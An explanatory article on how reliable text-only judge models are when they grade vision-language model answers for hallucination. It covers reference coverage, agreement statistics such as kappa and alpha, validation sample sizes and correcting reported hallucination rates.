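# How reliable are grading models that cannot see what the graded model saw

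## What a judge without the image can and cannot check

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It sometimes makes statements that the image contradicts or does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Earlier work mostly counted invented objects. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) widened the term to cover any description unfaithful to the image, such as a wrong colour or position.

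Checking answers by hand is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a judge, which is a model that grades another model's answer. A sighted judge receives the image, while a text-only judge receives the question, the answer and usually a reference, a text that stands in for the image. The text-only judge can only compare texts, so how well it can tell whether the answer is true of the image depends on how much of the image the reference describes.

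Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising models on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. A text-only judge is such a supervisor, and it is unusually easy to study because researchers can look at the image afterwards and find the judge's mistakes.

### One photograph, four references

In a hypothetical photograph of a market stall on a wet street, a woman in a green apron stands behind a table of oranges. A black bicycle leans against the table, and a dog is asleep underneath. Someone asks a model what the woman is selling, and it answers: "She is selling oranges. She is wearing a green apron, and there is a metal scale next to the fruit. A red bicycle leans against the table and a dog is sleeping under it." Two of these details are wrong. The bicycle is black, and there is no scale.

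A judge might get any of four kinds of reference for this picture:

- an object list: "woman, orange, table, bicycle"
- a short correct answer: "oranges"
- a couple of captions: "A woman sells oranges at an outdoor market" and "A fruit seller in a green apron behind her stall"
- a long description: "A woman in a green apron stands behind a table of oranges on a wet street. A black bicycle leans against the table. The shops behind her are closed."

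All four are accurate. They settle very different amounts of the answer.

| Claim in the answer | In the photograph | Object list | Short answer | Captions | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fruit is oranges | true | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
| The apron is green | true | not mentioned | not mentioned | confirmed | confirmed |
| The bicycle is red | false | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | contradicted |
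| A dog sleeps under the table | true | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| A metal scale stands by the fruit | false | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

In the last two rows, one claim is true and the other is false, but the judge cannot distinguish them with any of the references.

Benchmarks use all of these, sometimes in combination. MMHal-Bench, built by Sun and colleagues, gives the judge a list of objects and one human answer. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) checked its own scoring with a judge that received only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. *FREAK* (2026) gives the judge a typical wrong answer as well as the correct one, and its prompt forbids the judge to rely on common sense or its own view of the image.

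A judge can even work without a reference. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the judge gets only the prompt and the response. The prompts ask about content that is absent from the image, so any confident answer is known in advance to be a fabrication, and the judge only has to grade how elaborate it is. A separate set of rules determines how often hallucination occurs.

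How well a reference works depends on the question as well as on its length. *VisIT-Bench* (2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 had to carry out an instruction about each of 150 images, using only a text caption. Its output was correct in 91% of cases when people had written the caption for that particular instruction, and in 31% when a captioning model had written a generic one. GPT-4 was answering rather than grading, but a judge given the generic caption would lack the same facts.

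### Why anyone leaves the image out

Early judges had to work without the image. When Sun and colleagues built their benchmark, GPT-4's public interface accepted only text, which they give as their reason for supplying object names and a human answer. The LLaVA team had already used the same workaround to produce training data for their early open vision-language model. They generated about 150,000 conversations by giving text-only GPT-4 captions and object positions in place of each image. Sun and colleagues point out that some of this text did not match the images, and that automatic filters could not easily remove the mismatches.

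Text-only judging continued after judges could take images as input. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. Their judge compared each answer with the correct one, using only text, and returned 1 or 0. They argue that this avoids biases from the visual content and the weaknesses of vision-language models as graders. There is some support for this concern, as *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that judges that see the image systematically fail to penalise claims that contradict it. The image also seems to add little when a question has one known answer.

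Much of the rest is probably due to papers reusing older grading setups. In *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) graded their models on MMHal-Bench and a second benchmark, MM-Vet, using GPT-4.1 mini as a text-only judge, although it can take images. They kept the released grading prompts word for word to follow each benchmark's original procedure as closely as possible. That is a reasonable aim, but it meant they were still using a 2023 workaround in 2026.

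### When the reference does not mention a claim

When the reference confirms or contradicts a claim, the judge needs only reading comprehension, which current language models are good at. If the reference doesn't mention the claim, the judge can only consider how plausible it is, for example whether market stalls usually have scales or dogs sleeping under them. A judge reasoning this way would, if anything, accept the scale and flag the dog.

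The three-way verdicts used in several benchmarks do not solve this problem. In *CAPability* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo compares a caption with human annotations and returns "positive", "negative" or "miss". *Omni-Captioner* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns known details of a clip into multiple-choice blanks, with a "Not Given" option to separate captions that omit a detail from those that get it wrong. Both procedures check the answer only for items in the reference, so they catch omissions but do not test details that appear only in the answer, such as a metal scale.

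Absence from the reference is good evidence of absence from the picture only when the reference is complete for the kind of thing in question. CHAIR, an older measure that Jeong and colleagues also report, assumes this completeness and uses no judge model. It has a fixed vocabulary of objects, and it counts a mention of any of them as hallucinated if the object appears in neither the image's annotations nor its human captions. This seems fair for common objects in carefully annotated photographs, but nobody has a complete list of the colours, actions and small details in a picture.

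Plausibility does little to help a text-only judge spot false claims, because they mostly don't sound odd. Jeong and colleagues observe that hallucinated text remains fluent and plausible, so the text alone often gives little sign of the error. They attribute this partly to models relying on language patterns when the visual evidence is weak, and a text-only judge would use those same patterns to look for the mistake.

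Results on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, fit this account. POPE chooses its absent objects at random, by how common they are across the dataset, or by how often they occur with the objects in the picture (*Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, 2025). In the results that Sun and colleagues collected, every model did worst with absent objects that often occur with the ones shown. InstructBLIP's accuracy, for instance, fell from 88.6% with random objects to 65.2% with these. The models date from 2023, and the gap may well have narrowed since. But it is a problem for a judge that relies on which objects usually appear together, because the models did worst on the absent objects that such a judge would most expect to be there.

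A text-only judge can err on unmentioned claims by penalizing a true detail or accepting a false one.

*Describe Anything* (Lian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes a clear example of a judge penalizing a caption for details missing from the reference. The paper's captioning model described a man in a video, including how he raised and opened his hands as he talked. The reference caption mentioned only a man with short black hair, standing on the left in a black jacket, as if reporting news. The judge, a GPT model that could not see the video, gave the caption 1 on a five-point scale for hallucination, on the grounds that the correct answer did not mention the gestures and expressions. Lian and colleagues have an interest in defending their model's score, but they show the frames and say the gestures are there.

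In the example, the paper's model put the man in a denim shirt, while the reference has him in a black jacket. The judge could have found this conflict from the text alone, but its printed explanation does not mention it, and the paper does not discuss the omission.

### How coverage turns into error

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the first kind of error builds up. Let *c*, the coverage of the reference, be the share of the true statements an answer might make about the image that a judge can confirm from the reference. Let *q* be the probability that the judge flags a claim the reference does not mention. Assume, generously, that the judge makes no mistakes on claims the reference settles.

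The judge then flags a true claim only if the reference omits it, which has probability 1 − *c*, and the judge also decides against it, which has probability *q*. A single true claim therefore survives with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)*q*. A sound answer containing *k* claims survives only if all of them do, so the probability that the judge wrongly flags it is

1 − (1 − (1 − *c*)*q*)^*k*

Suppose a judge flags half of the claims that its reference doesn't mention, and each answer makes ten claims. If the reference covers 95% of what someone could truthfully report about a photograph, the judge will wrongly flag about 22% of sound answers. At 70% coverage, it will wrongly flag about 80% of them. Even 95% coverage would be extraordinarily thorough, and getting the error below 5% would take about 99%. The judge would also miss half of the false claims that the reference doesn't mention.

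One possible remedy is to make the judge more lenient or more strict. The MMHal-Bench prompt takes a similar approach by including a warning that the human answer may be incomplete and an instruction to be more cautious. Such an instruction changes *q* in the formula.

| *q* | Sound answers flagged, *c* = 0.95 | Sound answers flagged, *c* = 0.9 | Sound answers flagged, *c* = 0.7 | False unmentioned claims passed |
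|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 26% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 61% | 96% | 10% |

The judge catches more false claims in the lower rows of the table, but it also rejects more sound answers. Changing *q* cannot reduce both errors, because the judge applies the same *q* to the dog and to the scale. Reducing one error without increasing the other requires a better reference.

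This assumes that plausibility carries no information, which is too harsh. Suppose that, using plausibility, the judge flags 60% of unmentioned false claims and only 30% of unmentioned true ones. At a coverage of 0.7, it would still flag 61% of sound ten-claim answers and miss 40% of the unmentioned false claims.

The 80% figure is an overestimate because the formula also treats claims as independent, and in practice omissions cluster. Someone who ignores the background when writing a description leaves out everything in it, and a judge that accepts one background detail will probably accept the others. If all ten claims always had the same outcome, the figure would drop to 15%, the rate for a single claim. Actual judges presumably fall between 15% and 80%, but finding out where requires measurement.

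Length matters as much as coverage. When answers contain thirty claims instead of ten, a judge with *q* = 0.5 wrongly flags 53% of sound answers even at a coverage of 0.95. Long answers also contain more mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that as captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro grew longer, they captured more of the details in the clip, but a larger share of the details they mentioned was wrong. This makes a bad judge hard to spot. If it flags long answers merely because they contain many claims it cannot check, it will often be right that the answer contains a mistake, even when the claim it flagged is true.

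Lian and colleagues stopped using a reference caption after seeing gestures punished. Their benchmark, DLC-Bench, still has a text-only judge, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, but the judge answers 892 questions that people checked by hand against the images. Some questions ask about a detail that should be in the description. The captioning model gains a point for getting it right, loses one for getting it wrong and scores nothing for leaving it out. Others ask about a likely mistake, such as a part that objects of this type usually have but this one lacks, and the model loses a point for mentioning it. In the terms used above, this sets *q* to zero for everything outside the questions, then catches some of the errors that would otherwise be missed by predicting where models will go wrong. The model would not lose a point for the dog, and would lose one for the scale only if someone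 had thought to write a question about it.

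## How agreement between a judge and people is measured

To measure how often a judge is wrong, researchers ask people to grade some of the same answers and compare the verdicts. Most papers report percent agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. When hallucinations are rare, a judge can reach 90% agreement and still miss four in five of them. If the people didn't see the image either, they can miss the same errors as the judge, so high agreement doesn't show that the judge is right.

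### Reliability and validity

The vocabulary for measuring agreement comes from content analysis, a social-science method in which people sort texts, pictures or broadcasts into categories. A measurement is reliable if repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. It is valid if it captures what the researcher wants to know. For a hallucination judge, that is whether the answer is true of the image.

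Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, list stability, reproducibility and accuracy as kinds of reliability. Stability means that a coder reaches the same verdicts on a second pass. Reproducibility means that different people, working independently with the same instructions, reach the same verdicts. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, defines accuracy as agreement with a trusted standard and considers it the strongest evidence, but recommends testing reproducibility because trusted standards are rarely available. For example, there is no trusted standard for the tone of a newspaper article, though people can check verdicts on an image benchmark by looking at the picture.

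Reliability does not guarantee validity. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Similarly, a judge that flags every mention of a dog would be perfectly stable, even if its flags were wrong.

### What the people looked at

People can check a text-only judge by grading the answer themselves, either against the image or using only the text the judge read.

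A judge's agreement with people who saw the image is evidence that its grades are valid, because those people could check the answers against the image itself. If the people read only the text given to the judge, agreement shows that the judge interprets the reference as a person would. It cannot reveal errors caused by gaps in the reference, because the people lack the same information.

A careful person who had only the long description of the market stall could not tell that the dog was real and the scale was invented, and neither could the judge. If both accept details they cannot check, they will agree on the dog and the scale, and both will be wrong about the scale.

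Comparing the judge with text readers is still useful because it shows what to fix. Suppose a judge agrees with text readers on 95% of answers and with people who saw the images on 75%. A stronger judge model would hardly help, and the researchers need a better reference. If both figures are low, the judge is probably misreading the text it has. A paper might call either figure "agreement with humans", so anyone reading it has to check whether the annotators saw the images.

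The annotators also need to work independently. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, and that agreement is not evidence of reproducibility if people discuss difficult cases before deciding. By the same logic, annotators should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

### Two benchmarks with 90% agreement

Suppose people who have seen the images grade 200 answers on each of two benchmarks, A and B, and a judge grades the same answers. Half of the answers on benchmark A contain a hallucination, compared with one in twenty on benchmark B.

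| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| People and judge both flag the answer | 90 | 2 |
| Only the people flag it | 10 | 8 |
| Only the judge flags it | 10 | 12 |
| Both pass it | 90 | 178 |

Percent agreement, or *A*ₒ, is the number of shared verdicts divided by the total. It is 180/200 = 90% on both benchmarks.

The judges differ sharply in sensitivity, the share of hallucinated answers that a judge flags, but much less in specificity, the share of sound answers that it passes. On benchmark A, the judge scores 90% on both measures. On benchmark B, the judge flags 2 of the 10 hallucinated answers (20% sensitivity) and passes 178 of the 190 sound ones (about 94% specificity). Of its 14 flags, 12 are wrong. Its percent agreement is 90%, but a judge that passed every answer would reach 95%.

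Chance-corrected coefficients are meant to expose this. They start from *A*ₑ, the agreement that two raters would reach if their verdicts were unrelated, and calculate how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually used:

coefficient = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance. In Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, each rater keeps their own overall flag rate. If people flag a share *h* of the answers and the judge flags a share *j*, then

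*A*ₑ = *hj* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*)

On benchmark A, both rates are 0.5, so *A*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80. On benchmark B, people flag 5% and the judge 7%, so *A*ₑ is 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.12. Nearly all the agreement on benchmark B comes from people and the judge both passing most answers.

Scott's pi, from 1955, uses a single flag rate for both raters, the average *m* = (*h* + *j*)/2. Krippendorff's alpha does nearly the same for simple categories, with a small correction for sample size. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) proposed replacing kappa and pi with AC1, which uses a quite different chance term.

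| Coefficient | Chance agreement *A*ₑ | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *hj* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*) | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Scott's pi | *m*² + (1 − *m*)² | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as pi, corrected for sample size | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*m*(1 − *m*) | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because, for the same percent agreement, it is higher when the raters' flag rates differ. They think this penalizes raters for agreeing on how common a category is. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for testing reproducibility, but defend kappa as a guide to how much to trust the verdicts raters agree on, because an optimist and a pessimist both saying "buy" is better evidence than two optimists saying it. They add that the difference between the coefficients is usually small in practice, as it is here.

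None of these coefficients shows the direction of the errors, which is a more serious limitation for benchmark scores. Suppose that in all 20 disagreements on benchmark A, only the judge flagged the answer, and that the judge and people both flagged another 90 answers. Kappa would still be 0.80, but the hallucination rate would be 55% by the judge's labels and 45% by people's. In the original table, both rates were 50%.

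### Scores on a scale

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. A disagreement between 4 and 5 then matters less than one between 1 and 5, and ordinary kappa treats them alike. Alpha can take the size of each disagreement into account. Its general form, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives, is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement that the researchers observed and *D*ₑ the disagreement they would expect by chance. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two scores, for instance by squaring the difference. There is also a weighted version of kappa that works in a similar way.

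The choice of distance can change alpha greatly. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Treating the scores as unrelated categories gave an alpha of 0.48, and treating them as ranks gave 0.76. A paper that reports alpha for a scoring judge therefore needs to say which distance it used.

### The argument over rare hallucinations

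Many statisticians and social scientists find results like the kappa of 0.12 on benchmark B unreasonable. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low coefficient. In a more extreme example from Gwet, two raters classified 125 people and agreed on 118 of them (94.4%), but Scott's pi was slightly below zero.

Gwet argues that kappa and pi overestimate chance agreement, because raters guess only when they are unsure, so only some of their agreements can be due to chance. Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumption that raters agree half of the time when at least one is guessing. The estimate of how often at least one is guessing depends on how evenly they use the two categories. If they put nearly everything in one category, the estimate is close to zero, and so is the correction for chance.

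Artstein and Poesio reply that low values are justified on such data. Reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, raters can agree on most items without doing so. Reliability therefore depends on whether they agree on the rare cases. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, kappa and pi come close to the proportion of one rater's rare verdicts that the other rater also gave. On benchmark B, people and the judge flagged an average of 12 answers each and had 2 flagged answers in common, or 17%. A small further term lowers this to pi's 0.11. In Gwet's example, the raters put seven people in the rare category between them, but never the same person.

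For hallucination judges, Artstein and Poesio's argument is stronger, because the judge's job is to find bad answers and AC1 hardly measures whether it does. If the judge on benchmark B flagged 7% of answers at random, its expected AC1 would be 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the judge in the table. If it passed every answer, its AC1 would rise to 0.95. Kappa would be zero in both cases.

Kappa can be misleading when compared across benchmarks, as its critics point out. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half of the answers contain hallucinations, but 0.43 when only 5% do, even though it recognises each type of answer equally well in both cases. The lower kappa is still informative about that benchmark, where about two-thirds of the judge's flags would be wrong. But a reader who sees only the two kappas might wrongly conclude that the judge has become worse.

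The dispute over which coefficient to use has not been settled. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, by Zhao, Liu and Deng, analysed 22 indices, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing complaints about kappa and alpha since 2013. Papers that validate a judge with yes-or-no verdicts can avoid most of this dispute by printing the four counts (both said yes, both said no, only the judge said yes, only the person said yes). Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, as well as the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

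### What counts as good enough

Krippendorff's thresholds are the best known. Researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and draw tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. Artstein and Poesio trace how these thresholds became standard in language research. They note that Krippendorff's original description of the lower limit was "highly tentative and cautious", and that he later called even 0.80 a fairly low standard.

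Medical researchers often use a more generous scale by Landis and Koch, which labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. A kappa of 0.65 therefore counts as substantial agreement on their scale, even though the stricter convention considers it too low for even tentative conclusions.

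Neither convention was designed for judges. Whether a judge is good enough depends on the differences it has to detect. A judge that misgrades 10% of answers can separate a model that hallucinates in half its answers from one that hardly ever does, but it may be useless for ranking two models that are two points apart.

Papers also sometimes report that agreement was significantly better than chance, which is a very weak standard. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should ask how far agreement falls short of perfect, and whether they can tolerate the shortfall. In their newspaper example, the alpha of 0.76 had a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating alpha for each. They estimated a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.80.

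### How many answers people need to grade

Validation samples are often small. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 94 of 100 answers, the same rate that Sun and colleagues report for MMHal-Bench. A common way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two agreements and two disagreements, which gives *p* = 96/104 = 0.923, and then take

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/104)

The interval runs from about 87% to 97%. The true rate of disagreement could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 13%, a fourfold range.

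The estimate of sensitivity is less precise because it depends only on the hallucinated answers in the sample. Benchmark B has ten, and the judge found two of them. The same method gives an interval from about 5% to 52%, even though people graded 200 answers. The usual large-sample formula gives an interval for kappa from about −0.09 to 0.32 on benchmark B and from 0.72 to 0.88 on benchmark A.

Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance, according to Artstein and Poesio. At the average flag rate of 6% on benchmark B, this would take about 1,400 answers. Selecting extra answers that are likely to contain hallucinations, for example from weaker models, takes less work and gives a better estimate of sensitivity, but percent agreement and kappa from such a sample don't describe the benchmark.

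All of these intervals assume that the answers are independent. If ten models answer a question about the same photograph, and the reference for that photograph omits a dog, the judge may make the same mistake on all ten answers. Researchers should then bootstrap by resampling whole images instead of single answers, which usually gives a wider interval.

### Correcting a hallucination rate

If researchers know how often a judge makes each type of mistake, they can correct the hallucination rate it reports. Let *θ* be the prevalence, meaning the true share of answers that contain a hallucination, and let *f* be the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of hallucinated answers that the judge caught and sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

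*f* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for *θ*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

*θ* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge from benchmark A flags 30% of a new model's answers, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80 = 25%.

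*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges. Uncorrected scores err in a predictable direction. One example in the paper is a judge that catches 70% of incorrect answers and accepts 90% of correct ones. If it were used to measure hallucination, it would report too high a rate when fewer than 25% of answers are hallucinated and too low a rate when more are. A true rate of 5% would appear as 13%, and a true rate of 60% as 46%. This makes good and bad models look more similar than they are, but it doesn't change their order as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

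Lee and colleagues also calculate an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which researchers estimate from a calibration set of human-graded answers. Running the judge on more answers cannot remove this uncertainty. In one of their cases, an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human-graded answers, however many the judge grades. They suggest first grading a small pilot set of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then collecting more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty.

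*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, is a good example of how to report such a correction. The study used a model to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. It gives the counts behind the model's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), so readers can see how much evidence there is for each. Its intervals allow for error in both figures and come from resampling whole papers, because pairs from one paper are not independent. It also states its main assumption, that the model's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

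### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator.

For the judge on benchmark B, *J* is only 0.137, so each percentage point of flagged answers raises the corrected rate by more than seven points. If this judge flagged 6% of a new model's answers, the corrected rate would be −2%, which is impossible. At 7% it would be 5%, and at 10% it would be 27%. The interval around that 27% runs roughly from zero to 80% because the calibration sample is small. The judge from benchmark A is far more useful, since its corrected rate of 25% has an interval from about 19% to 31%, assuming it has graded enough answers for the uncertainty in *f* to be negligible.

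The correction can also go wrong with a good judge if the judge's error rates differ between models. Lee and colleagues prove that the formula still works when the calibration answers come from a different mix than the test answers, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. If that condition holds, researchers could calibrate a judge once and use it for many models.

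Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that condition fails. In a simulation of two models with a true difference of five points, as the judge's *J* for the two models moved apart, shared calibration eventually made the comparison more biased than the raw scores did. Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only knowledge test. On the biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. In the worst case, shared calibration reversed the result and gave a confidence interval that clearly favoured the wrong model.

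Text-only judges seem especially likely to have this problem, because their errors depend on how much each answer says beyond the reference. At 95% coverage, the judge in the earlier arithmetic wrongly flagged 22% of sound ten-claim answers and 53% of sound thirty-claim ones. Suppose a terse model gives ten-claim answers and a wordy one gives thirty-claim answers, both hallucinate in 20% of their answers, and the judge catches 90% of those hallucinated answers. The judge will flag about 36% of the terse model's answers and 60% of the wordy model's. If researchers measure the judge's error rates on the terse model and use them to correct both results, the corrected hallucination rates are 20% and 56%. The correction widens the gap from 25 points to 36, even though the models hallucinate equally often.

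Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model, along with the difference and its interval. Sharing calibration between models requires an interval that includes zero, but such an interval is not enough, because a small sample may fail to detect a difference. Another option, PPI++, starts from the human grades for each model and refines the estimate with the judge's verdicts on answers people did not grade. It held up well in Fiedler's simulations, even with weak judges. However, people have to grade answers from every model in the comparison, which removes part of the saving that led researchers to use a judge.

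### Two validation reports

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports limited validation of its model judges. Its dataset pairs each picture that contradicts common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with a sentence for a model to complete. Two model judges checked the quality of the completions, and saw the image when the completion was supposed to match it. Two graduate students then rated 20 items. The judges and the students gave exactly the same score in 65% of cases for how well completions matched the image, and in 35% for how well they matched common knowledge.

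With 20 items, these figures have intervals of about 43% to 82% and 18% to 57%. Agreement rises to 100% and 85% if scores one point apart also count, but the judges' average scores were above 4 on a five-point scale, and when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, most will be within a point of each other. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect. They also averaged the two students' scores before comparing them with the judges' and do not report how often the students agreed with each other, so readers cannot tell whether 35% reflects poor judges or a vague question. The study did give the students the image where it was needed.

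In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave vision-language models an image with a caption of a different scene and asked what was in one or the other. GPT-5.4 mini then judged from text alone whether each answer came from the image, the caption or neither, using human captions in place of the image. People classified 100 of the same answers and agreed with the judge on 88. The paper's full table of verdicts gives a kappa of 0.78.

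The table also shows a weakness that is not visible in the overall figure, which is that the judge found only 2 of the 13 answers that people put in the "neither" category. Agreement on whether an answer was valid, meaning that it came from either source, is 89%, but kappa is only 0.24. The judge counted 98 of the 100 answers as valid, while people counted 87. This makes the paper's finding that most models gave valid answers almost every time less reliable. Its main measure, whether a model used the source it was asked about, is more reliable because the judge confused image and caption only once in the 87 answers that people considered valid.

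Hua and colleagues found that the judge missed cases because it was too lenient with short, vaguely related answers, which came from older models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The judge's error rate therefore varied with the model it was grading, as in Fiedler's experiments. In one example from Hua and colleagues, the picture showed a very old woman in blue standing in front of a pile of objects. InstructBLIP answered that a girl in a blue uniform was holding a banana, and the judge accepted this as coming from the image.

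The people in this study received the same instructions and text as the judge, so they did not see the images either. If a model correctly described something the human captions left out, the people were no better able than the judge to tell that the description was correct.

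## Questions with one short right answer

Text-only judging is easiest when a question has one short right answer and the judge only decides whether the model gave it. If the question is what the woman at a photographed market stall is selling, and the key (the stored correct answer) is "oranges", a judge can tell without the photograph that "she sells oranges" matches the key and "apples" does not. In published checks, judges doing this kind of matching agreed with people on about 90% of answers or more. But those checks mostly test the matching, and a benchmark can still give wrong scores if the key is wrong or the model adds something false after a correct answer.

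In the earlier formula, *k* and *c* are both 1, because the judge checks a single claim and the answer key settles it. The judge can then go wrong only by misreading, and it still has to recognise the same answer in different words. Yang and colleagues, for example, tell their judge to accept synonyms and watch for unit conversions.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that language models graded free-form answers significantly more accurately when they matched them to an answer key than when they judged without one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a key tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

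### Yes-or-no questions in HallusionBench

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, contains 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images. People edited 181 of the images, often so that the right answer changed. One edited map swaps Delaware and Arizona, which catches models that answer from memory instead of reading the map.

The judge, GPT-4, received the question, the key and the model's answer, but no image. Guan and colleagues prompted it to imagine being an intelligent teacher and return "correct" if the answer did not conflict with the key, "incorrect" if it did, and "unclear" if it was ambiguous. An unclear answer counted as wrong, except on the 178 questions that came without an image, where an unclear answer was reasonable. GPT-4's verdicts varied between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output most repeatable, so they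 ran it three times and averaged the scores.

They also graded two models' answers by hand.

| Score (%) | GPT-4V, graded by people | GPT-4V, graded by judge | LLaVA-1.5, graded by people | LLaVA-1.5, graded by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.58 | 65.28 | 47.12 | 46.94 |
| Easy questions | 79.56 | 75.60 | 50.77 | 49.67 |
| Questions about edited images | 38.37 | 37.67 | 29.07 | 29.77 |
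| Images with every question right | 44.22 | 39.88 | 25.43 | 24.86 |

Guan and colleagues call the differences negligible. The overall scores differ by 26 questions for GPT-4V and 2 for LLaVA-1.5. However, similar totals do not show that the judge and the people agreed on individual answers. If the judge had wrongly passed 50 of LLaVA's answers and wrongly failed 52, the totals would also differ by 2. At least some disagreements did cancel out, because the judge was harsher than people on LLaVA's easy questions and more lenient on those about edited images. The paper does not compare the verdicts answer by answer, so readers cannot calculate percent agreement or kappa.

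The judge also lowered the better model's score more, which narrowed the gap between the two from 20.5 points to 18.3. The stricter measure in the last row magnifies the judge's mistakes, since a single wrong verdict can make a model fail the whole image, and GPT-4V's score dropped 4.3 points on that measure. The paper's headline result compares GPT-4V's human-graded score, 31.42% of question pairs right, with other models' scores, which mostly came from GPT-4. The judge's figure for GPT-4V was 28.79%.

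### VisionThink's 1,000 cases and HALP's 200

Yang and colleagues report the best result, a user study of 1,000 cases that found no misclassifications by their VisionThink judge. The judge's verdicts serve as a training reward. When a check finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 0.3%.

I would not put much weight on that figure, though the judge may well be good. Perfect agreement on 1,000 answers would be surprising even between two careful people grading independently. The paper describes the study in one sentence and does not report who the users were, how the cases were chosen or whether the users saw the images. It also does not specify whether they graded the answers themselves or reviewed the judge's verdicts. If they reviewed verdicts, they may have let doubtful ones pass.

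*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether it will hallucinate, before it has written anything. GPT-4 supplied the hallucination labels used to train and test the predictors. It labelled eight models' answers to 10,000 questions, working from the question, the answer key and the model's answer. The questions came from six existing benchmarks, including HallusionBench and POPE. About 66% were yes-or-no and 20% were open-ended.

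Three expert annotators independently labelled a stratified sample of 200 examples. Their agreement with each other was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. GPT-4, the judge, matched their consensus in 97% of cases, but Kogilathota and colleagues do not give a chance-corrected figure for it or say what they stratified the sample by.

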